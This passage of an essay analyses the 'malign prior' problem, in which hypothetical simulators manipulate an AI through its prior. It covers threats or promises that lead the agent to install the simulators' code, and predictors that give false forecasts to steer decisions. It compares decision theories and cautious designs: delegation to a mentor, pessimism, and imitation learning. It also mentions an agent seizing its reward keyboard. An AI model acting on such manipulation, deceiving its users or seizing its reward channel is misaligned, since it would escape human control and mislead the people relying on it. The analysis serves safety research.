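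The result shows that bad priors exist, but it doesn't show that a sensible designer would choose one. Leike and Hutter consider the reference machines behind their examples unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They suggest measuring how many bits each machine needs to imitate the other. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run programs written for the original. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the original also needs bits to describe the policy, so an agent that uses the original machine gives little weight to a hell that enforces a long, arbitrary list of instructions.

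According to the simulation argument, a short program might produce a universe whose inhabitants write the long list themselves, so the program wouldn't have to include it. This would give a hell-like hypothesis substantial weight even under a prior that nobody designed to be dogmatic. Whether any program does this depends on the same unmeasured lengths as the rest of the argument.

Leike and Hutter attribute the fault to a lack of exploration and discuss BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed to explore more. Its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it is, whatever its reference machine. BayesExp would eventually disobey the instructions and find that no punishment follows. But it must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet its performance standard by walking into a trap, because the best it can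 do there may be easy to achieve and worth almost nothing. In the replacement case, an agent that tries everything will eventually try installing the simulators' code.

### When the system only forecasts

A system that takes no actions and only answers questions would have no code to exchange for a reward, and punishment would not threaten it. Kosoy told Filan that building such a system still doesn't solve the problem, because the simulators can have it output whatever prediction will cause irreversible consequences that benefit them.

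False off-policy predictions can mislead people who use the forecasts to make decisions. Suppose a government asks how well each of three plans would work. The true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the simulators want the third plan, so the system forecasts 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The government picks the third plan and gets the result it expected. It never tries the other two, so the system's record remains perfect. A participant in the discussion of the 2025 post objected that error bounds do not rule out such false predictions about choices that people are unlikely to make.

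The simulators can also tell a lie that people will eventually discover. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, people want to know what a person would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They use a predictor to get the answer in advance, and give the predictor the real answer when the year is over. Alien civilisations guess what data the people will have given their predictor, build predictors of their own, and feed them the same data, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the people's system. The people's predictor has no way to distinguish itself from the aliens' predictors, so it may give the message a high probability.

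Suppose the question is how to build a safe AI, and the predictor answers with a complete program, which people run in January. In December, after the program has been running for eleven months, the person comes out of the room with a different design. The predictor now has decisive evidence against the simulation hypothesis and may answer the next question correctly. The correction reaches everyone it should, because nobody has replaced the predictor or its readers, but it comes too late to stop people from running the program.

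Practice questions wouldn't have warned the readers, and each honest answer would have made them trust the system more. Unlike the agent in the replacement case, which can judge only by its own beliefs, the readers don't have to share the predictor's prior. They can inspect the program, ask someone else, or wait until December to compare it with the person's own design. But they built the predictor to save a year, and waiting would use up that year.

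## Whether a different decision theory would refuse

The agent in the replacement case takes the action with the highest expected utility. That rule is incomplete, because the agent also needs a way to work out what would follow from actions it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate the difficulty with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so to evaluate any other, it has to imagine a world in which it acts differently. Decision theories differ in how they construct that imagined world. Some participants in the dispute over malign priors suspect that the agent goes wrong at this step, and that it would keep its code if it used a better decision theory.

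### Three decision theories

In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by supposing it has learned that it will take the action, updating its beliefs, and estimating how well things are then likely to go.

Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. The agent imagines an outside intervention setting its action, holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause, and works out what the action would change. Soares and Fallenstein describe causal decision theory as the academic standard.

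An agent using updateless decision theory finds the policy that is best judged from before it has observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observations. In the version Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent also treats its choice as the output of a computation. Its copies run the same computation, and accurate predictions of the agent match the output, so the agent evaluates each option as if they will all give the same answer.

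Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent assumes some fixed probability *p* that the other program cooperates. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does its copy. An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that an identical program will cooperate too. An updateless agent cooperates because one computation determines both moves. Even if the other program makes the same move only 90% of the time, an agent that cooperates gets 1.8 on average and one that defects gets 1.2.

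Choosing actions because they are evidence of good outcomes can also lose money. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay, and explains this to the AI in the request. An evidential agent pays because paying means that there is no scandal, although the payment can't affect whether there is one. An agent that would pay if asked loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

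### The three theories in the replacement case

To compare the theories, suppose each universe has a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's goal is being met there. The score is 0.8 wherever nobody interferes and falls to 0 in our universe if the agent installs the simulators' code. The odds are 1,024 to 1 that the agent is in the simulation. The simulators can predict whether the agent will comply, and they go ahead only if they expect it to.

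The table shows the threat and the promise separately. With the threat alone, the simulators leave their universe at 0.8 if the agent installs the code and cut it to 0 if the agent refuses. With the promise alone, they raise it to 1 if the agent installs the code and leave it at 0.8 otherwise. Each cell lists the value of installing the code first, then the value of keeping the old code.

| Decision theory | Threat alone | Promise alone |
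|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.799 and 0.001: installs | 0.999 and 0.800: installs |
| Evidential | 0.799 and 0.800: keeps | 0.999 and 0.800: installs |
| Updateless | 0.799 and 0.800: keeps | 0.999 and 0.800: installs |

The causal agent complies without making any bargain. It believes it is almost certainly in the simulation, where its action would cause the simulators to reward or punish it, so it doesn't have to think that it can influence another universe.

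Two participants in the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether a causal agent would refuse. One argued that it would only make payments in the universe it believes it is in, so it wouldn't trade with universes that are "more real" according to its prior. The other replied that distant agents can still influence a causal agent, even though it doesn't try to influence them. If it concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it should obey according to causal decision theory. The first participant objected to calling this a trade, but the name doesn't change what the agent does.

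The evidential agent refuses the threat because the simulators wouldn't have simulated an agent that refuses, so refusing would be evidence that it is in our universe. But it prefers refusing by less than 0.001, and this preference depends on what the agent thinks would make it refuse. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it, so it treats that action as evidence of damage. If the agent in the replacement case would refuse only after such an accident, its refusal would be no evidence about what the simulators had decided, and it would install the code.

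The updateless agent adds up the scores of both universes, weighted by its prior. If its policy is to refuse, the simulators have no reason to make the threat, so both universes stay at 0.8. The updateless agent does better than the causal agent because it counts the simulators' decision to make the threat as a consequence of its own policy. Its observations never changed the odds, so ignoring them doesn't help it here.

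But it accepts the promise, because refusing would forgo a gain of 0.2 in a universe with nearly all the weight to save 0.8 in one with almost none.

### Counterfactual blackmail

A causal agent is also vulnerable to threats when nobody is simulating it and all its beliefs are true. In an example Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, the honest researcher has the trading AI's source code and has written a computer virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure the AI will pay.

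Once the virus is out, a causal agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay never faces the choice. Better predictions would not help the causal agent, because its predictions are already correct.

An updateless agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy can never be worse than choosing each action after the observation. An agent that chooses a policy can always match the responses of an agent that chooses after observing, but the second agent can't always match the first.

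Causal decision theory itself recommends committing to refuse if the agent can do so before the researcher obtains the source code, and a causal agent would pay for that chance. Similarly, a causal agent that is about to be copied and then face its copy expects to get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it first rewrites itself to cooperate. After the copying, it sees the other program as independent and has no reason to rewrite itself. Its preferences are the same at both times, but what its choice can cause has changed.

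### A protective rewrite that the agent declines

Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent that can rewrite itself would correct only part of its own decision theory. At any given time, it would rewrite itself to follow the policy with the best causal effects from then on. This protects it in situations that begin after the rewrite, but not in ones that have already begun.

In the variant called retro blackmail, the researcher has already copied the agent's original source code but hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. The researcher will use the original code to predict whether the agent rewrites itself and whether it then pays. If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher will predict this and leave it alone.

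The causal agent reasons that the prediction depends on the researcher's copy, which its present choice can't affect, so it compares its options separately for each prediction. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | The researcher predicts refusal and keeps the virus back | The researcher predicts payment and releases it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| The agent stays as it is | 0 | −100 |

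The rewrite never helps in this table and sometimes costs $50 million, so the agent declines it. If the agent is certain that its copy would also decline, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the rewrite. But if the researcher is accurate, two of the four cells are impossible, and the agent loses $100 million by declining the rewrite and nothing by making it.

In the replacement case, the simulators can predict the agent's behavior from its design, and nothing the agent does now affects that prediction. Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself to refuse all simulators. If it reasons causally, it concludes that the rewrite can't prevent a threat and can only expose it to punishment. It therefore declines a rewrite that would protect it from the simulators and accepts the one they want.

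Choosing whole policies does not fix this by itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that compares policies only by their causal effects refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in the retro version. To refuse there too, it must also treat its choice and the researcher's prediction as outputs of the same algorithm, and ask what would follow if that algorithm gave a different answer. They call this a logical counterfactual and say that no fully satisfactory formal account of it exists. The updateless agent that refuses the simulators' threat relies on a logical counterfactual.

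### When refusal removes the reason for a threat

The case for refusal depends on what simulators can expect to gain. Suppose a simulation uses resources they value at *c*, and they value the agent's compliance at *g*. If the agent complies with probability *q*, they expect to gain *qg*, so the simulation is worthwhile only if *qg* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *g* is 1,000, *q* must be above one in a thousand. If they can predict that an agent will certainly refuse, they have no reason to simulate it.

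In practice, even an extremely small chance of compliance may be enough to motivate the simulators, because they stand to gain everything our AI would have controlled. A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that simulating an AI that hasn't yet become very powerful would also take very few resources. If *g* is a billion times *c*, the simulators will stop only if the chance of compliance is below one in a billion, so an agent that usually refuses would still be a good target.

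Whether an agent's refusal deters simulators also depends on other agents. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that if every civilisation distrusts the universal prior and refuses to use it for decisions, nobody will put resources into influencing it. This fails if some civilisations don't notice the problem or can't coordinate. Simulators who have already worked to influence those civilisations may be able to target one more agent with little extra effort, so that agent's refusal may not change their plans.

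Arbital's entry notes that a distant superintelligence would prefer to make our AI believe in the simulations without running them. The attempt would then take almost no resources, so even a tiny chance of compliance would justify it. A commenter answers that an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would not be fooled, so the superintelligence would have to run the simulations. This objection holds only if the AI can accurately predict a mind that may be far more capable than its own.

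### Simulators who ignore the refusal

A commenter on the 2025 post argued that the simulators would target an agent's prior only if the agent would act as though they had succeeded. On this view, if the agent ignores the simulators when deciding, the probability that they are simulating it is zero.

Refusing can change which programs fit the agent's record of observations, even though it doesn't change a hypothesis's prior weight, which depends on the length of its program. For example, if a program describes simulators who abandon the simulation when they predict refusal, it won't produce the refusing agent's observations, so it loses its posterior weight.

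Refusal has no such effect on a program whose simulators never try to predict the agent, or who carry out threats regardless of the consequences. Suppose a fraction *s* of the simulation hypothesis's weight belongs to simulators like these. In the example with the threat alone, refusing loses 0.8 in that fraction of the simulators' universes and saves 0.8 in ours. At odds of 1,024 to 1, refusal is the better policy only if *s* is below 1/1,024. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than ordinary physics, *s* must be below about 10⁻³⁰.

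Nobody has estimated *s*. Simulators who make threats without checking whether the threats work would waste resources, so they may be rare. But the defence fails if they make up more than one part in 10³⁰, and this argument is much too weak to show that they are that rare.

### A fault of belief or of choice

The same participant proposed that malign priors may be much more a problem of decision theory than of belief. Another replied that a decision theory can't recommend anything without a model of the situation, which the agent gets from its prior. To the agent, malign hypotheses are simply beliefs about the world. It can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, since the conclusion that they are would be another belief.

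The first participant answered that the agent could calculate the probability of each hypothesis separately for each choice it might make, including the choice to ignore the simulators. The second asked what fact about the world this would change, and how an agent could disregard its own model's predictions. The first participant conceded that nobody had formalised the idea.

The second participant then gave a version without simulators. The agent's model is a black box that starts to predict an enormous loss from most of the available actions, and the agent can't tell whether the prediction comes from a natural danger or a threat. Suppose the model predicts disaster if the agent crosses a bridge. The agent should stay off the bridge if it is rotten. But if someone is threatening to blow it up because they expect the agent to give in, a policy of crossing anyway might have prevented the threat.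 The predicted loss can be the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know the reason for the prediction before it can apply a policy of refusing threats.

Christiano and Kosoy discussed a similar question in the comments on Xu's essay. Christiano thought that ruling out malign hypotheses would basically require a decision-theoretic approach, in which an agent evaluates actions by their effect on what it values and uses inductive prediction only as a tool for doing so. Simulators might then control most of the agent's predictions about its own experiences, but not most of what it cares about. He added that this protection would fail if designers defined the agent's values by using the universal prior on its experiences, for example to learn what a person wants.

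Kosoy observed that the attack is structured like acausal bargaining, in which parties who can't affect each other each act on a prediction of what the other will do. She thought it plausible that a decision theory that blocks such bargaining would also block the attack. That would work against simulators whose influence depends on a deal, but a causal agent already makes no such deals and would still comply because of what it believes.

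She also gave a reason not to disregard simulators altogether. If the simulators' preferences explained the exact value of a physical constant that nobody could otherwise explain, the AI would have evidence that it was in a simulation. She asked Christiano whether the AI should use that evidence to reason about the world. If it should, then an AI whose decision theory always ignored simulators would sometimes disregard a true explanation.

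Counterfactual blackmail shows that a bad decision theory can ruin an agent even when its beliefs are accurate. But under any of the three theories, an agent will act on the promise if its prior gives enough weight to the simulators' universe, and a new decision theory cannot correct that prior.

### Paying for benefits in another universe

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) objects to building agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) from the start. It describes updatelessness as basically a form of acausal bargaining, in which an agent accepts a loss in its own universe for a benefit in another universe that may not exist.

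In the post's example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of turning down the $10 has an expected value of $500, compared with $5 for a policy of taking it. An updateless agent therefore turns down the $10 even after seeing the coin land on tails and knowing it will get nothing in return.

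This is a good policy if heads really was as likely as tails. But an agent that starts from something like the universal prior may give up resources for benefits in every universe to which that prior gives weight, including many that its designers already know are not theirs. The post calls such an agent "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior". It describes this as an alignment failure even if the agent becomes powerful enough to spare those resources, because later evidence never corrects the errors in its prior.

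For example, suppose the agent in the replacement case sees something a million times more likely in the ordinary world than in the simulation. For a causal agent, the odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simulation to about 977 to 1 against it, so it keeps its code. But suppose the simulators have promised the reward only if the agent's policy is to install their code whatever it sees. An updateless agent still weighs the two universes at 1,024 to 1, so it installs the code to secure the reward in the other universe, even though it knows it is almost certainly in ours. The causal agent is in danger when the evidence arrives after the rewrite, but the updateless agent may make the rewrite even when the evidence arrives first.

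A participant in the discussion of the 2025 post argued that neither updateless nor causal decision theory protects an agent whose prior overweights the simulators' universe by a few orders of magnitude. The simulators can offer an updateless agent a trade that would be fair if the prior were right, and the agent will overvalue it. They can also run many simulations of a causal agent, which will then overestimate the probability that it is in one.

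*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* recommends that agents keep updating at least until they are smarter and more knowledgeable than their designers. Designers could deny an agent the ability to rewrite itself until it reaches roughly human intelligence, or try to build one that doesn't initially want to. Continued updating would keep the agent from making sacrifices for universes that observation can rule out, but it wouldn't eliminate a simulation hypothesis that matches every observation.

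The post accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would choose to become updateless about future decisions, and argues only that it has no strong reason to undo the updates it has already made. The participant who compared the two mistakes was also hopeful about real AI systems, expecting the first superintelligences to rely on common sense, as people do, and to formalise their decision theory only after long thought. Soares and Fallenstein give a reason for doubt, since a causal agent that thinks carefully about retro blackmail still declines the rewrite that would protect it.

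An agent that stops updating too early keeps acting on the errors in its prior. If it waits, it will treat any threat it has discovered by then as a fixed fact, even if a policy of refusal would have prevented that threat. It may also have concluded by then that it is in a simulation.

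## Acting cautiously while hypotheses disagree

A designer could leave the agent's beliefs alone and restrict what it may do when its hypotheses disagree. In the replacement case, the agent still gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of about one in a thousand. That hypothesis predicts that the agent will lose everything if it installs the simulators' code, and a cautious agent might decide not to install it because of even a small chance of that.

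### Choosing by the worst case

One cautious rule ignores the weights. For each action, the agent finds the worst result predicted by any hypothesis it considers plausible, then picks the action whose worst result is best. The first two rows below use the payoffs from the example of the test that would reveal the true hypothesis.

| | Ordinary world | Simulation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
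| Replace the code | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the code, after a harsher threat | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |

At first the rule ranks both actions equally, because each has a worst case of 0. If the simulators then threaten a worse outcome unless the agent replaces its code, replacing it becomes the cautious choice, even if their hypothesis is no more probable than before.

Setting a floor of 0 on utility would block the harsher threat, but the simulators could instead offer a less harmful program. If that program would still get a utility of 0.05 in the ordinary world, the agent's worst case is 0.05 if it installs the program and 0 if it keeps its own code, so it installs the program.

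Choosing at random helps a little. If the agent keeps its code with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 0.8*q* in the ordinary world and 1 − *q* in the simulation. The lower of the two is highest when *q* is 0.56, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.44 in either world. But if keeping its code yields −*L* in the simulation, the best *q* is 1/(1.8 + *L*), which is 0.36 when *L* is 1 and 0.08 when *L* is 10. The agent therefore rewrites its code more often as the threatened loss grows.

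Infra-Bayesianism, a framework Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses the worst case more sparingly. In another episode of AXRP, Kosoy explained that it deals with worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. Ordinary Bayesian theorems guarantee that an agent's predictions will approach the truth if one of its hypotheses is exactly right, but guarantee little otherwise.

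An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of probability distributions, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. In one example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and a hypothesis might fix every second bit at 0 and leave the others open. An agent that learns this can bet safely on the fixed bits, even if no computer could predict the rest.

The agent has a prior over these sets. To value a policy, it finds the policy's worst expected utility within each set and averages the results, weighted by the prior. It therefore assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

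This doesn't make the agent refuse the simulators. If the simulation and the ordinary world are separate hypotheses, the agent averages over them and still replaces its code. If a single hypothesis leaves open which world is real, the agent plans for the worst case, and the harsher threat works again. Kosoy's answer to the simulators relies on a physicalist extension of the framework, which changes what the hypotheses describe.

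Kosoy also told Filan that updating each distribution in a set separately can lead an agent to abandon its earlier plan. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself in advance to keep to the plan. Kosoy and Appel therefore generalised the convex sets to objects with a consistent update rule.

### Why the agent can't try everything

An agent could settle some disagreements by experiment, but a thorough experimenter eventually does something it can't undo. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this for asymptotically optimal agents such as BayesExp in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position.

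Suppose an agent presses a button five times and never again, although it often has the chance. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which a sixth press brings perfect rewards forever. The agent would do badly in that world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after the sixth press, the seventh, and so on. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action repeatedly in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

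If a course of action has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 0.00005. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation. They assume that no agent can get nearly perfect rewards forever in the real world, but the result also holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

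The button in the imagined world comes with the same sort of promise that the simulators make, and an agent that must do well in every computable world can't ignore either promise.

AIXI can stop exploring when it no longer considers the risk worthwhile, and the paper calls this reasonable. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and stops handing over control. Its designers have to trust the mentor not to cause whatever harm they fear from exploration.

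### Handing a decision to an adviser

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also gives the agent an adviser who can act in its place. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes how the world works and how the adviser behaves.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls "sane". A sane adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has at least some fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can still be unskilled. For example, an adviser that chooses at random is sane in a world without traps.

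The agent works in intervals of fixed length:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and plans to follow the policy that is best under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis gives it no chance, the agent delegates the decision.
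3. It updates its weights on what the adviser did and what happened next, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

In the earlier example with two worlds, action *a* is safe in the first and a trap in the second. The agent wants to take *a* because it has picked the first world. But a sane adviser would never take *a* in the second world, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes *a*, which rules out the second world, so one delegation solves a problem that no agent could solve safely alone.

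Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the most it could earn, is at most proportional to the fourth root of 1 − γ. Except with small probability, the number of delegations is at most proportional to the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its value and the bound on delegations becomes ten times as large. Delegations stay limited because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each delegation is expected to remove at least a certain amount of it.

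This rule can also protect the agent in the replacement case. Installing the new code is the best action under the simulation hypothesis, but under the ordinary hypothesis it is a trap that a sane adviser would never enter. The agent therefore delegates, the adviser keeps the old code, and nothing terrible happens. The original agent is still there to observe the result of a test it wouldn't have run itself.

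However, the agent must still be checking the ordinary hypothesis. At odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, any discard threshold above about 0.001 would already have eliminated it. With no remaining hypothesis counting against the installation, the agent would go ahead without asking. Kosoy's theorem limits the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, but it assumes that all hypotheses start with equal weight, and a malign prior violates that assumption. Her analysis also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

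### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine delegation with worst-case planning. Their agent selects hypotheses about the world in descending order of weight until the selected set holds more than a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the deterministic policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set. Raising β makes the agent more pessimistic because it has to consider more hypotheses.

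To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever every policy's worst-case value is 0.

That second condition applies to the choice in the table. Keeping and replacing the code both have a worst case of 0, so an agent that considers both hypotheses asks the mentor what to do. At odds of 1,024 to 1, the simulation hypothesis has a probability of 0.9990. An agent with β at 0.95 would consider only that hypothesis and install the code without asking, while an agent with β at 0.9995 would also consider the ordinary hypothesis and ask the mentor.

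This agent might still accept the gentler program that earns 0.05 in the ordinary world, since the program's worst case is above 0. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem explains how more pessimism can prevent that. For any kind of event that has never happened, such as the agent installing a program of a certain type, the agent's hypotheses include a world identical to the true one until the event occurs, after which the reward is 0 forever. If β is close enough to 1, the agent considers this hypothesis, and the worst case for causing the event is 0. The agent will then either find another policy with a positive worst case or defer to the mentor.

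The copy is much like the hell that Leike and Hutter used to build a dogmatic prior, but here it discourages the agent from doing something new. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, because the theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within the time and memory limits that define the agent's hypotheses.

The chance that the agent causes such an event without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true world and *c* is the weight of the copy relative to it. Suppose *w* is 1/1025 and the event takes an extra ten bits to describe, so *c* is 1/1024. Then β must be within about 10⁻⁸ of 1 to guarantee a chance of at most 1%. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one, β must be within about 10⁻³⁵ of 1.

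The protection also depends on how broadly the event is defined. Once the mentor has approved one useful upgrade, "the agent installs new code" has happened, and the theorem no longer applies to that event. It still applies to "the agent installs this particular program", but that event may take many more bits to describe. Each extra bit halves *c*, so the designer must halve 1 − β to keep the same guarantee.

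Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that the real rewards never fall below some positive amount. They prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero. They can't say how long either takes, and the agent is not practical to compute unless its hypotheses are very simple.

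A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter consider a hypothesis in which the agent acts inside a very accurate model of the real world, and its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try to seize the keyboard to test this hypothesis. A pessimistic agent that also considers a hypothesis in which its reward is the operators' satisfaction would expect little reward from seizing it. Cohen and Hutter caution readers to give the danger more weight than this reassurance, because they have proved neither.

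### Acting where models of a person agree

An agent that only imitates a person has no reward, so the simulators cannot influence it with promises or threats about reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator. Its hypotheses are models of a demonstrator, and each gives the probability of every action the demonstrator might take next. The simulators could still influence the imitator by predicting the demonstrator correctly for years and then making one false prediction.

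The imitator considers a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the heavier ones. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model passes because 0.09 is 9% of the first three models' total of 0.99. The fourth has only 1% of the total for all four, so the imitator ignores it.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

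| | Turn left | Turn right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose one leading model predicts that the demonstrator will certainly install the simulators' code, and another predicts that the demonstrator will certainly refuse. The minimum probability across the leading models is then 0 for both actions, so the imitator is certain to ask the demonstrator. It can't install the code on its own while any leading model assigns that action probability 0.

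Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. About half a million models describe how she might choose. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations it had to make.

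The true model is guaranteed to stay among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. Setting α to a hundredth of *w* therefore limits the risk of losing the true model to 1%. The guarantee also limits how often the imitator asks. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most *A*(24/*w* + 12)/α³, where *A* is the number of possible actions. The imitator may never stop asking, but its questions become rarer.

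This bound is extremely loose. If the travel agent's models all start with equal weight, it allows about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps at which the imitator is certain to ask. The imitator actually asked 487 questions. Since α has to be smaller than *w*, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/*w*. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

They suggest that the imitator could first watch the demonstrator for a while, since this usually raises the true model's weight before the imitator starts to act. They acknowledge that this won't help much if many models behave almost exactly like the true one during that time, which malign models would do on purpose.

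Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, provided the true model stays among the leading ones. They name two weaknesses. The imitator's models must include an exact description of the demonstrator, which is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer must also estimate *w* to choose α, and they can offer no general advice on how to do that.

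### When the true hypothesis is heavily outweighed

All these methods fail if the agent doesn't consult the true hypothesis. Christiano raised this objection to a threshold of one billionth, because he thought there was a significant chance that malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

If the designer lowers the threshold far enough to include the true hypothesis, the agent may have to ask too many questions. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and the agent consults every model with at least as much weight as the true one. Each time two models disagree, the demonstrator's answer eliminates at least one of them. If the malign models together have *R* times the weight of the true one, at most *R* of them can each have as much weight as it does, so they can cause at most *R* questions.

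That might be tolerable if *R* is 1,024, but if *R* is 2¹⁰⁰, asking one question a second could take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Christiano expected the number of questions to depend on the square of the ratio for people who act partly at random, because a malign model could then shift the probabilities only slightly each time.

The number of questions also depends on how the malign weight is divided among models. One question would eliminate a single malign model that held all of it. The worst case requires an enormous number of malign models, each with the same weight as the true model and each making its false prediction at a different moment. Even with only one malign model, though, the agent must set its threshold low enough to keep a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

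If Michael Cohen's guesses about program length are right, the ratio is far smaller than this and the agent could use a much higher threshold, but nobody has been able to measure those lengths.

Christiano also raised two practical objections. Efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many could make a system need far more computation. Cautious systems might also all stop to wait for help at once, and waiting may not be safe. Kosoy replied that an efficient method could still consider several plausible hypotheses. For example, engineers could train a second neural network to make the opposite of each prediction and compare how easily the two networks learn. To prevent many systems from stopping at once, she proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the rest.

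Kosoy conceded that a simulation hypothesis can have a much shorter bridge rule. She first argued that if the ratio were huge, we would probably be in a malign simulation, but later added a note saying she had been wrong.

Her main reply was to change the prior. It would still favour physical laws with short descriptions, but it would weight bridge rules by how easy they are to compute. Each bridge rule would be a simple machine that turns the output of the physics into the agent's observations. To generate one, she would draw a number of states from a distribution with a very high average and connect that many states at random. Every hypothesis would have the same large allowance for its bridge rule, so the simulators would gain little from a shorter one.

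Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem. The physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible program, and the bridge rule could use its allowance to pick out any one of them. Kosoy answered that her random machines heavily penalize this. If a machine has a million states, the chance that it contains the parts needed to pick out a particular ten-bit program is roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, whereas the penalty for including the program in the physics is only a factor of 2⁻¹⁰.

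Christiano still worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. He preferred to build a predictor that reasons as well as the simulators do, so that it would notice any flaw they noticed. Kosoy thought most flaws would help the simulators little, because a prior that wrongly favours certain universes also favours simulators who evolved in them. Those simulators would tend to share the bias and target universes like their own. She had only sketched her proposal, but she expected that someone could turn it into a theorem.

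## Changing what the agent believes about its place in the world

Every cautious method in the previous section works only if the ordinary hypothesis has enough weight for the agent to consult it. Kosoy's randomly built machines would help by giving every hypothesis the same large allowance for its bridge rule. Her main proposal, the physicalist extension of infra-Bayesianism, removes the bridge rule.

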